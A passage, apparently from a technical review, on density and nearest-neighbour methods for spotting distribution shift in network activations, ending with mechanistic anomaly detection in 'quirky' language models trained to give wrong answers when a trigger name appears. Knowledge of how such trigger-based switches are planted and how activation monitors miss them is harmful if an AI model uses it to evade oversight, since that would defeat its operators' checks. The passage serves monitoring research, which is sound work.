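$$\text{squared error} \approx \frac{A}{n h^d} + B h^4$$

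Here A and B depend on the density and the kernel. The best bandwidth is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), and the error at that bandwidth shrinks as n^(−4/(d+4)). Using a hundred times as much data cuts the error 40-fold for a single score, but by only about 16% in 100 dimensions.

Silverman's 1986 book tabulates the sample sizes needed to estimate a standard normal density at its centre with a mean squared error below 10% of the squared true density, using the best bandwidth for that point. The table stops at ten dimensions, but the same calculation extends it to 100. The right-hand column gives the bandwidth from Scott's rule, which Kim and colleagues used. The rule multiplies the standard deviation by n^(−1/(d+4)).

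| Dimensions | Required sample size | Bandwidth for 60,000 points, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 768 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 842,000 | 0.46 |
| 100 | over 10⁹³ | 0.90 |

With 100 neurons and MNIST's 60,000 training images, the bandwidth would be 0.90. Each bump would then be almost as wide as the whole dataset along every coordinate, so the estimate is hardly local. If half the images had a value of −1 on one coordinate and half had +1, the estimated density along that coordinate would dip by only about 3% between the two groups. Fitting each class separately leaves about 6,000 images per class and raises the bandwidth to 0.92. Halving the bandwidth of 0.90 would require 2¹⁰⁴ times as many images.

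The bumps are wide, but the points are still far apart. If the 100 coordinates were independent and standard normal, a typical image would lie 10 standard deviations from the centre of the data. The nearest of 60,000 training images would be about 10.6 from that image, further than the centre. The estimated density would come mostly from the outer tails of a few bumps, and ranking images by this density would be close to ranking them by nearest-neighbour distance.

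Ordinary points also have low densities when there are many dimensions. About half of a ten-dimensional normal sample lies where the density is less than 1% of its peak, compared with 0.2% of a one-dimensional sample. So errors that affect only rare scores in one dimension affect much of the ordinary data when there are many.

Real activations are less extreme than this because neurons in the same layer are often correlated. A layer with 100 neurons may vary mainly along ten or twenty directions. This may be why the KDE did so well on some MNIST layers. The operator can't tell from the number of neurons alone how much data is enough.

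### One density per channel

*Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by estimating many one-dimensional densities. A convolutional layer produces a set of maps called channels, each showing where a certain feature occurs in the image. The researchers average each map to a single number and fit one KDE per channel to these averages from 5,000 random training images. They set the bandwidth from the distances between neighbouring values.

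The final score is a weighted sum of the densities over all channels and layers. The weights come from a logistic regression fitted to separate training images from adversarially altered copies. The densities don't depend on class labels, so the method also works for networks that don't classify images, such as those that outline brain structures in a scan.

On four other image datasets, the AUROC was between 0.98 and 0.99 for a CIFAR-10 network and between 0.95 and 0.99 for a CIFAR-100 network, which distinguishes 100 kinds of object. The method did better than six other detectors in all but one of these eight comparisons. On brain scans from a different site or of a different type, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97. A KDE on the scans themselves had an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.93. Bishop used that approach in 1994 on inputs with only 12 coordinates.

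The researchers also tested how much of the gain came from the KDE and how much from the single channels. For the CIFAR-100 network, the table shows the percentage of images from other datasets that each version missed at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| New images | Gaussian, whole layer | KDE, whole layer | Gaussian, per channel | KDE, per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.5% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
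| TinyImageNet | 24.3% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| LSUN | 28.7% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| iSUN | 29.5% | 33.5% | 7.5% | 6.1% |

The KDE did worse than the Gaussian on three of the four datasets for whole layers, but better on three of the four for single channels. This would be expected if dimension were the KDE's main problem. On CIFAR-10, however, the KDE did slightly better for whole layers than for single channels, so dimension can't be the only factor.

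Density estimates on single channels can also miss unusual combinations of common values. Suppose two channels are almost always high together or low together, and a new image has one high and the other low. Both values are common, so both densities are high, and so is any weighted sum with positive weights. Erdil and colleagues write that the regression accounts for dependencies between channels. It can do so when it sets the weights, but its only input for each image is the separate densities, which don't show that the combination is unusual.

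### A vote among layers

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) describes SelfChecker, which checks a network's predictions using a KDE for every combination of layer and class. For a new image, SelfChecker finds the class with the highest density at each layer. If that class differs from the network's prediction in at least half of the selected layers, SelfChecker provisionally raises an alarm.

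Some layers are misleading, so the system tries every combination of layers on a validation set and keeps the best combination for each predicted class. For one network on Fashion-MNIST, a vote among all layers caught 33% of the errors, while the selected layers caught 51% but raised false alarms from 2.5% to 3.5% of correct predictions. A second vote then suggests an alternative class and can cancel or add alarms. On another Fashion-MNIST network, this step cut false alarms from 323 to 91 and lost only 26 of 402 correct alarms.

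Across ten pairings of a network with a dataset, SelfChecker flagged an average of 60.6% of wrong predictions and 2.0% of correct ones. Dissector, a competing method, flagged 60.1% of wrong predictions and 7.7% of correct ones. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare SelfChecker with the network's own class probabilities, which they consider unreliable. One CIFAR-10 network assigned probabilities above 70% to 75% of its wrong predictions. But probabilities that are too high can still be generally lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones, as they were in Weiss and Tonella's experiments.

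SelfChecker assumes that deployed inputs resemble the training data, so it isn't designed to detect shift. For a classifier, it uses only the order of the class densities. If an image lies far from all the training data, every density is tiny, but one of them is still the highest. If the class with the highest density in the layers matches the network's prediction, SelfChecker raises no alarm.

Networks that steer a car have no classes, so the researchers flagged low densities instead. This caught 99% and 93% of the dangerous episodes in recordings from two simulated self-driving systems, with false alarm rates of 9.4% and 4.6%. But such episodes were rare, so the published figures for the first system imply about 400 false alarms for 201 correct ones.

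### Lane errors in a 2026 driving audit

In September 2026, Advani, Hogale and Kumar published *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, which compares monitors based on activations with monitors based on outputs. One of the networks they studied, LaneSegNet, maps nearby lanes from the images of seven cameras. They counted a frame as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than half a metre from the real lanes they matched. They left out frames without any match, so the results don't cover the cases where the network missed every lane.

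Their density monitor fits a mixture of Gaussians instead of a KDE. It first standardises the activations and uses principal component analysis to reduce them to the 128 directions with the most variance. The number of Gaussians is chosen between 32 and 64, and each has its own centre and widths but no correlations between coordinates. The model is parametric, but with dozens of components it can follow several groups in the data. The score is again the negative log density.

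The other monitors are neural networks trained to predict failures from labelled frames. The table gives the AUROC on 4,439 validation frames:

| Monitor | Uses labelled failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Density of averaged camera features | no | 0.636 |
| Density of road features from each camera | no | 0.679 |
| Density of bird's-eye-view features | no | 0.729 |
| Trained on camera and bird's-eye-view features | yes | 0.780 |
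| Trained on the predicted lanes | yes | 0.825 |
| Trained on the features and the predicted lanes | yes | 0.811 |

Low density predicted lane errors, but less well than the network's own output did. The best density monitor flagged 16% of frames, in which the lanes were off by 0.66 metres on average, compared with 0.47 metres in the rest. It did worse than the output partly because it had no labels. Among the monitors with labels, the one given only the predicted lanes still did better than the one given only activations. Adding activations to the predicted lanes gave no clear gain, changing the AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008).

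This comparison doesn't measure shift detection, so a density monitor could still be useful for that. How hard a road scene is to map doesn't always match how unusual it is. Advani and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wiederer and colleagues on predicting the paths of other road users. In that study, a density model of the activations detected new kinds of scenario, while a model trained on labelled errors was better at predicting the errors.

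## Nearest-neighbour distance in place of a density

A KDE fixes the width of its kernels, so the number of reference points within that width of x varies from place to place. A nearest-neighbour method instead fixes the number of points, k, and measures the distance from x to the k-th nearest. The distance score that beat the KDE in the surprise adequacy studies already relied on the single nearest training image.

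### From a distance to a density

Let r be the distance from x to its k-th nearest reference point. The ball of radius r around x contains k of the n points, a share of k/n. If the density hardly varies within the ball, the probability of landing in it is about f(x) times the ball's volume, V r^d. Here d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 in one dimension, π in two). Setting the two equal gives the nearest-neighbour density estimate:

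$$\hat f(x) = \frac{k}{n\,V\,r^{d}}$$

With k = 2, we can use the five response lengths from before (1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 hundred words). At 300 words, one reference response has this length and the next nearest is 1 unit (100 words) away, so the estimate is 2/(5 × 2 × 1) = 0.2. At 600 words, both neighbours are 2 units away, so the estimate is 0.1. At 1,200 words, the second neighbour is 8 units away, so the estimate is 0.025. The KDE estimates at these three lengths were 0.187, 0.023 and 0.00003.

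The estimate is the same as that of a KDE with a flat bump whose bandwidth, r, changes with x. For 10,000 standard normal scores and k = 50, r is about 0.006 at a score of 0 and 0.44 at a score of 3. The relative error from noise is about 1/√k, or 14%, at both scores, while the fixed bandwidth of 0.168 gave 2% at 0 and 19% at 3. A larger k, like a larger bandwidth, reduces noise but increases bias. With k = 50, the ball around a score of 3 already reaches far enough towards the centre to make the estimate 27% too high.

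Beyond the data, the estimate is too high by much more. At a score of 5 it is about 700 times the true density, whereas the KDE was 90 million times too low. The estimate falls only in proportion to 1/r, so the area under its tail is infinite and it isn't a proper density.

The ranking is still usable because k, n, V and d are the same for every new item, so ranking items by estimated density is the reverse of ranking them by the distance r. The operator can set a threshold on r without computing the density. This also avoids having to choose d when a layer has 512 neurons but its activations vary mainly along a few dozen directions.

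### Foreign images and a network's features

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel searched for nearest neighbours in a network's hidden layers. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) turned such distances into p-values. The method tests at each layer whether the neighbours from one class are significantly closer than those from the others, and gives no prediction if there is too little evidence for any class.

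In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) dropped the classes and used only the distance. They trained a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and recorded the 512 activations of its second-to-last layer for each image. They then scaled these vectors, called features, to length 1. The score of a new image is the distance from its vector to the 50th nearest training vector. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, so the false alarm rate is 5%.

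The comparison was with the Mahalanobis distance, with one Gaussian per class, although every class failed a normality test. The table shows the percentage of images from five other datasets that each method missed:

| Training and score | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.94 |
| Ordinary, nearest neighbour | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.15 |
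| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | 1.5 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 16.52 |
| Contrastive, nearest neighbour | 2.4 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 8.1 | 23.0 | 11.07 |

With ordinary training, the nearest-neighbour score has a better average than the Mahalanobis distance but does worse on three of the five datasets. Its average is better because the Mahalanobis distance misses most of the LSUN and Places365 images. For an operator who expected only house numbers (SVHN), the Mahalanobis distance would have been the better choice.

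The lower half of the table uses features from supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. These features cut the average miss rate by 18 percentage points for the nearest-neighbour score and by 21 for the Mahalanobis distance. Changing the score cut it by only 9 points with one set of features and 5 with the other, so the features mattered at least as much as the score.

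The foreign images hardest to detect came from CIFAR-100, whose small photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other kinds of object. Even with contrastive training, the nearest-neighbour score missed 38.83% of them, compared with 45.50% for the Mahalanobis distance.

### A million reference images, or 1% of them

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet-1k, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes. They used 2,048 features and k = 1,000. With contrastive training, the nearest-neighbour score missed 38.47% of foreign images, compared with 63.24% for the Mahalanobis distance.

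With ordinary training, the gain over other methods was less clear. The nearest-neighbour score missed 54.68% of foreign images, slightly less than the 56.48% missed by ODIN, a detector based on the network's class probabilities. The whole advantage came from one of the four foreign datasets, Textures, where the nearest-neighbour score missed 11% and ODIN missed 50%. ODIN missed fewer images in the other three, which contain photographs of plants, animals and scenes.

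The researchers also kept a random 1% of the reference images and lowered k from 1,000 to 10. The miss rate rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%. Since k/n is unchanged, the ball around a new image is about as large as before and the bias is similar. The noise grows from about 3% of the density to 32%, but that hardly affects the ranking in so many dimensions. When the features fill the whole sphere, a 1% larger distance makes the density given by the formula about 700 million times lower.

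Searching all the reference images added about 3.4 milliseconds per image to the network's 7 milliseconds, and searching 1% of them added no measurable time. An operator can therefore often save computation by using a smaller reference sample, but still needs many held-out images to set the threshold.

Without dividing the vectors by their length, the miss rate on ImageNet was 61 points higher, and the detector missed nearly every foreign image. Length matters because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than foreign ones. Two vectors of equal length are further from each other than from the origin when the angle between them is more than 60°. A foreign image with a short vector lies near the origin, so it can be closer to the reference vectors than they are to one another.

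Another change to the features, capping unusually high activations, lowered the miss rate from 38.47% to 26.45%.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues also prove that their detector makes the same decisions as an estimated version of the best possible classifier. The proof assumes that foreign images are spread evenly over the region where the density of familiar images is below some level, and are absent everywhere else.

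The reason for this assumption is easier to see in a more general argument by Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For any false alarm rate, the detector with the highest power ranks items by the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{foreign}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

Flagging the items with the lowest familiar density is optimal if the numerator is constant, but the ranking can be wrong if it varies. Suppose image B has twice the familiar density of image A, but foreign images are 100 times as common at B. The ratio is then 50 times higher at B, yet a density threshold still flags A first. CIFAR-100 images are probably like B in this respect, because they are similar to the reference images and concentrate in the same parts of feature space.

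The theorem also concerns the estimated density, which approaches the true density only as k grows and k/n shrinks. The error bound that Sun and colleagues cite contains the terms 1/√k and (k/n)^(1/511), where 511 is the dimension of the sphere. With k = 50 and 50,000 images, these terms are 0.14 and 0.987. If the features filled the sphere, no feasible number of images would make the second term small. The detector must therefore work because the features vary along far fewer than 511 directions, or because foreign images are so distant that a poor estimate is enough.

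### What even a perfect density misses

*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that the ranking of points by density depends on the units used to describe the data, even if the density is exactly right. More data or a better estimator therefore can't remove this dependence.

Suppose response lengths in hundreds of words have the density e^(−x). A one-word response (x = 0.01) then has a density of 0.99 and a 300-word response (x = 3) has a density of 0.05, so the one-word response looks more ordinary. If the company records the natural logarithm of the length instead, it has to multiply each density by x, which gives 0.01 and 0.15, and the 300-word response looks more ordinary. Both densities are correct, and the responses and their probabilities are the same. Distances to neighbours also change with the scale, and foreign data that are spread evenly on one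 scale are not spread evenly on the other. The company therefore has to choose the scale or features from knowledge of what counts as unusual.

High dimension causes a different problem, which is that the point of highest density can be far from nearly all samples. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 coordinates, the density is highest at the origin and about 10²¹⁷ times lower at a distance of 31.6. Yet nearly all samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7 from the origin, because the volume at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹ and outweighs the fall in density. A detector that flags the 5% of samples with the lowest density flags everything beyond about 32.8 but passes a point at the origin, where practically no sample would land.

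Nearest-neighbour distance fails here too. With 10,000 reference points, the nearest one to the origin is about 29 away, while the nearest one to an ordinary new sample is about 41 away, so the origin looks more familiar than an ordinary new sample. Dividing vectors by their length rules out the origin, but the same effect can occur on the sphere. If all reference vectors are at 60° to some average direction and otherwise random, they are typically about 76° from each other, so a vector in the average direction is closer to them than they are to one another.

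Researchers found similar failures in image-generating models that assign each image a density. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) describe a model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles that gives images of house numbers a higher density than its own training images. Another model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but the researchers never saw the model generate one.

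### Testing for a typical density

Nalisnick and colleagues propose to flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. The average of −log p(x) over the distribution is its entropy, H. For a batch of M new items, their test computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|$$

and flags the batch if this difference is too large. They estimate H from the training images. To find the threshold, they draw many batches of size M from held-out images and record how large the difference becomes when nothing has shifted.

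In the normal example, −log p(x) is a constant plus half the squared distance from the origin. Its standard deviation across samples is about 22, and its value at the origin is 500 below the average, so the test flags even a single item there.

Detecting smaller shifts requires a batch of outputs. If the −log p of foreign items is 10 higher on average, a single foreign item is still well within the normal variation. For a batch of 100, the standard deviation of the average is only 2.2, so the shift is 4.5 standard deviations. Averaging doesn't help an operator who needs a decision on each output.

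A larger batch doesn't help the test detect foreign items with typical densities, because the test reduces each item to one number, its density. A vector with 31.6 in its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere has the same density as an ordinary sample, so it passes, as would a whole batch of such vectors. A standard normal coordinate would almost never be that large, so a check on single coordinates would find the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test can fail for any amount of data if the typical region of the foreign distribution lies inside that of the model. This is more likely for models with high entropy, because their typical regions are larger.

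They report that the test detected foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the type of model. They also mention that Choi and colleagues considered the same explanation for the high densities and concluded that it wasn't crucial.

### A better density in feature space

Järve and colleagues suspected that the earlier failures came from estimating densities of pixels, so they trained a diffusion model on the 512 features of an image classifier instead. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from data step by step. To compute a density from it, one follows a vector along the path from data to pure noise and adds up how much the path stretches or compresses the space.

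They compared this density with the nearest-neighbour score and with simpler estimates on three standard benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC for foreign datasets that the benchmark classes as near (such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 network) or far:

| Familiar images | Foreign images | Nearest neighbour | Diffusion density | Gaussian | KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
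| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The nearest-neighbour score, then three years old, did better than the diffusion density in every row. Among the nine methods in the main comparison, it ranked first for near images on CIFAR-10 and was never more than about two points behind the best. It needs no training, whereas the diffusion model took over three hours to train on a graphics processor for each CIFAR dataset and almost 19 hours for ImageNet-200.

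Järve and colleagues conclude that densities in feature space can be competitive, which fits the CIFAR results. They suggest that the diffusion model was too small for the 200 classes of ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100, the densities of familiar test images had drifted from those of the training images, possibly because of overfitting. A threshold based on the training images would then raise too many false alarms.

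The KDE was close to chance on ImageNet-200, and dimension alone can't explain this. With a small bandwidth, a KDE ranks items roughly by distance to their nearest neighbour, so it should give similar results to the nearest-neighbour method on the same vectors. The nearest-neighbour method divides each vector by its length, but Järve and colleagues don't mention doing this for the KDE. This step mattered so much on ImageNet-1k that it may explain much of the gap between the two methods.

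### From images to text

An image classifier produces one feature vector per image, but a language model produces one for every token. The usual solution is to average them, which can hide a shift. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and foreign texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text's average is near (0, 0), so neither a density nor a distance computed from the averages can separate the familiar texts from the foreign ones.

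AP-OOD uses weighted averages instead. It learns a set of directions from the reference texts and, for each direction w, gives every token vector z a weight proportional to exp(β z·w), so tokens that point in that direction count for more. It averages the new text's tokens with these weights and measures how far the result extends along w. It subtracts the same quantity computed for all reference tokens together, squares the difference and sums the squares over all directions. If β is 0, all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many directions as coordinates, the score becomes the Mahalanobis distance between averages.

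The researchers tested a summarisation model, an English–French translation model and Pythia-160M, a small general language model. They gave the detectors the model's internal vectors either for the input text or for the text it generated. These are the average AUROCs over several foreign datasets:

| Model and text | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, input | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
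| Summarisation, output | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Translation, input | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | 0.75 |
| Translation, output | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Pythia-160M, input | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was second to AP-OOD on the outputs of the summarisation and translation models. It did much worse on the inputs of the summarisation model, where it missed 99% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail at a false alarm rate of 5%, while AP-OOD missed 13%. It was the weakest of the five methods tested for Pythia and did worse than chance on posts from the forum 4chan, with an AUROC of 0.39.

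Much of the difference seems to come from the averaging. With β set to 0, Hofmann and colleagues' method missed 59% of foreign inputs to the summarisation model on average, about as many as the nearest-neighbour score (61%). With β = 0.25, their method missed 4%. The comparison didn't include nearest-neighbour distance on the weighted averages, so the results don't show that the distance itself is unsuitable for text.

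In these tests, AP-OOD was trained only on familiar texts, but the researchers chose β and the number of directions by checking how well each version detected a separate set of foreign texts. An operator without suitable examples might choose worse settings. This tuning probably doesn't explain AP-OOD's whole advantage on summarisation inputs, because even the worst setting with unequal weights missed only 25%.

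On translation, every method improved only slightly. AP-OOD still missed 70% of foreign texts when it used the outputs, and 94% of those from one set of news articles. Hofmann and colleagues add that large language models are difficult because their training data are often secret and so broad that it is unclear which texts are foreign. A company that monitors its own chat model can avoid part of this problem by using the recorded test outputs, instead of the training data, as the reference sample.

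## Hidden activations of language models that switch to wrong answers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the shift by changing the inputs. A language model can also start answering differently while the questions stay much the same, and an operator who doesn't know the right answers may not notice. To test whether the activations reveal this switch, researchers need models that switch on cue.

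Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight existing language models further on 12 sets of questions, one set at a time. Every question has two possible answers. If the prompt contains the name Alice, the model learns to answer correctly. If it contains the name Bob, the model learns to follow a rule that is often wrong. Six of the tasks are:

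| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Accept it if the first digit is one too high |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Check the second sentence for words such as "not" |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Check whether it lies east of Greenwich |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 inhabitants? | Check whether its country is among the ten most populous |
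| Science | Is this the right answer to the question? | Check whether it appears in the accompanying text |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Look for words from a list of 2,000 positive words |

Alice's prompts represent the evaluated regime, and Bob's represent the shift. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to detect such a switch from the model's internal activations, without knowing in advance what triggers it. All the results below assume that nobody has trained the model to evade the detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) warns that this may not be true in practice.

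### Trusted answers to easy questions

People can usually check a model's answers only when the questions are easy, so Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Alice's and Bob's questions.

For each layer, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the right answer from the layer's activations. The probes' outputs form one vector per question, with one coordinate per layer. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of this vector from the trusted ones. The average AUROC for telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. With one of the best types, the AUROC was 0.994 for inference but only 0.83 for science questions and 0.79 for questions about who wrote a book. On those last two tasks, the models' answers differed less between Alice and Bob.

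The AUROC is computed only on hard questions, so it doesn't measure how well a threshold works when the operator sets it on easy ones. Suppose the distances have a mean of 10 for Alice's easy questions, 12 for her hard questions and 15 for Bob's hard questions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.98. But a threshold of about 11.6, which flags 5% of Alice's easy questions, also flags 64% of her hard ones, although the model answers them in the trusted way.

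Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be difficult to choose for this reason. Conformal p-values don't solve the problem, because hard questions are not exchangeable with the easy ones in the held-out set. The operator would need trusted answers to hard questions and doesn't have them.

### Sixteen names instead of one

If all the trusted prompts contain the name Alice, a detector can succeed just by flagging prompts without that name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each. The trusted examples used four of the names that replaced Alice, and the test examples used 12 other names from each group. With the same detector on Mistral 7B, this change improved the AUROC only on modular addition and lowered it sharply on many other tasks. Part of the earlier success may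 therefore have come from recognising a name.

They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared several features:

- Activations have 4,096 coordinates at each layer.
- Attributions estimate how much the model's preference for one answer would change if a single attention head gave its average output. (An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens.) Each layer has 32 heads, so its attribution vector has 32 coordinates.
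- Probe shifts estimate how much such replacements would reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's answer.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One detector counts the active features that were never active on trusted examples.
- A normalizing flow is a network that transforms the activations into a simple distribution, which gives an explicit density.

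They also tried a probe for common misconceptions and a score for how easily a rephrased prompt changes the answer.

### Local outlier factor

Most of these features were used to compute either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor (LOF), which assumes no shape for the distribution. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed LOF in *LOF* (2000) to measure how much of an outlier a point is. It compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so a distance that is normal in a sparse region can count as unusual in a dense one.

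The calculation starts with the distance r(b) from each reference point b to its k-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from x to b is the actual distance or r(b), whichever is larger, which keeps tiny distances within a cluster from adding noise. Let m(x) be the average reachability distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. The local density at x is 1/m(x), and

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(x)} \frac{m(x)}{m(b)}$$

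where N_k(x) contains the k nearest neighbours of x. A value near 1 means that x lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a much larger value marks an outlier.

Suppose a reference sample contains short replies of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 words and essays of 500, 510, 520, 530 and 540 words. With k = 2, a new 19-word reply has an average reachability distance of 5.5, compared with 1.5 for its neighbours, so its LOF is 3.7. A new 550-word essay has an average reachability distance of 20, compared with 15 for its neighbours, so its LOF is 1.3. LOF therefore ranks the reply as more unusual, while the distance to the second-nearest neighbour ranks the essay as more unusual, because that distance is 20 words for the essay and 6 for the reply.

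LOF still depends on k and on the scale of the features. It also has no universal threshold, since a score of 1.3 could be ordinary in one dataset and extreme in another.

### Results for ten tasks

The table shows the average AUROC across tasks for detectors fitted without any test examples. Johnston and colleagues didn't test every combination on both models.

| Feature | Detector | Llama | Mistral |
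|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | LOF | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.741 | 0.816 |
| Attributions | LOF | 0.730 | 0.850 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis | 0.639 | 0.827 |
| Probe shifts | LOF | 0.737 | 0.852 |
| Probe shifts | Mahalanobis | 0.652 | 0.846 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | 0.737 | – |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | 0.737 | – |
| Normalizing flow | Density | 0.581 | – |
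| Misconception probe | Raw score | – | 0.642 |
| Rephrased prompts | Raw score | – | 0.506 |

The explicit density from the normalizing flow had the lowest average on Llama. The Mahalanobis distance on the same transformed activations did much better.

Scores differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The scores below combine all layers, and an asterisk marks tasks on which the model had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.

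| Task | Llama: activations, LOF | Llama: attributions, Mahalanobis | Mistral: activations, LOF | Mistral: attributions, LOF | Mistral: attributions, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.812 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.970 |
| Multiplication | 0.919 | 0.663 | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.949 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.999* | 0.885* | 0.815* |
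| Squaring | 0.915 | 0.949 | – | 0.966 | 0.942 |
| Inference | 0.558* | 0.536* | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.908 |
| Hemisphere | 0.583* | 0.551* | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.814 |
| Population | 0.581 | 0.498 | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.877 |
| Science | 0.572* | 0.383* | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.600 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.322 | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.404 |

On the inference task, LOF on the activations performed close to chance for both models. The Mahalanobis distance on attributions reached 0.908 for Mistral but only 0.536 for Llama (0.532 from layer 31 alone). However, Llama had not learned Bob's rule for inference, so there was little to detect.

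Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but the published average of 0.762 for LOF on Llama's activations includes all ten tasks. Without the three tasks marked with an asterisk, it would be 0.843. LOF still scores lower on Llama's activations than on Mistral's, averaging 0.80 and 0.93 respectively on the five unmarked tasks with scores for both models. Most of this gap comes from the population task.

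### Feature, estimator or task

Changing the estimator usually made little difference. LOF had a higher average than the Mahalanobis distance in all six comparisons on the same feature, by 0.006 to 0.091. On activations, the AUROCs of the two detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so a layer that was hard for one was almost always hard for the other.

The choice of feature mattered more on some tasks. For inference on Mistral, switching from activations to attributions raised the AUROC of LOF from 0.513 to 0.957, so nonparametric estimation can work on this task despite the low score on activations. Attributions may have done better because they have 32 dimensions rather than 4,096, which makes their density easier to estimate, or because they leave out whatever has no effect on the answer. But on sentiment the same switch lowered the AUROC from 0.658 to 0.432. An operator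 using only one of these features for both tasks would have done badly on one of them, and joining the two features into one vector didn't improve the averages.

The task made the largest difference. Every detector in the second table did well on Mistral's addition and poorly on its science questions. Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the average activations for the two groups of names were, relative to the overall spread:

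$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here tr(Σ) is the total variance over all coordinates. The Mahalanobis detector never did well on activations with S below 0.01 and rarely did poorly on those with S above 0.1. But the operator can't calculate S in advance, because doing so requires examples of Bob's behaviour.

The researchers' definition of difficulty also tied the right answer to difficulty. In the population task, large cities count as easy and small ones as hard, so the right answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all her hard ones. In the science task, over 99% of the right answers changed in the same way. When Bob says "yes" to a hard question, he resembles the trusted examples more than Alice does, which may explain some of the AUROCs below 0.5. But LOF still reached 0.987 on Mistral's population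 questions, so a change in the mix of answers doesn't always make the detector fail.

A detector can also score high without finding wrong answers. Bob's rules often give the right answer, and the detectors did about as well on those questions as on the others. LOF on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.841 where Alice and Bob agree and 0.807 where they disagree. On modular addition, Mistral had hardly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, yet LOF separated the groups almost perfectly. LOF may have picked up the model's internal distinction between the names.

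### Learning from unlabelled test examples

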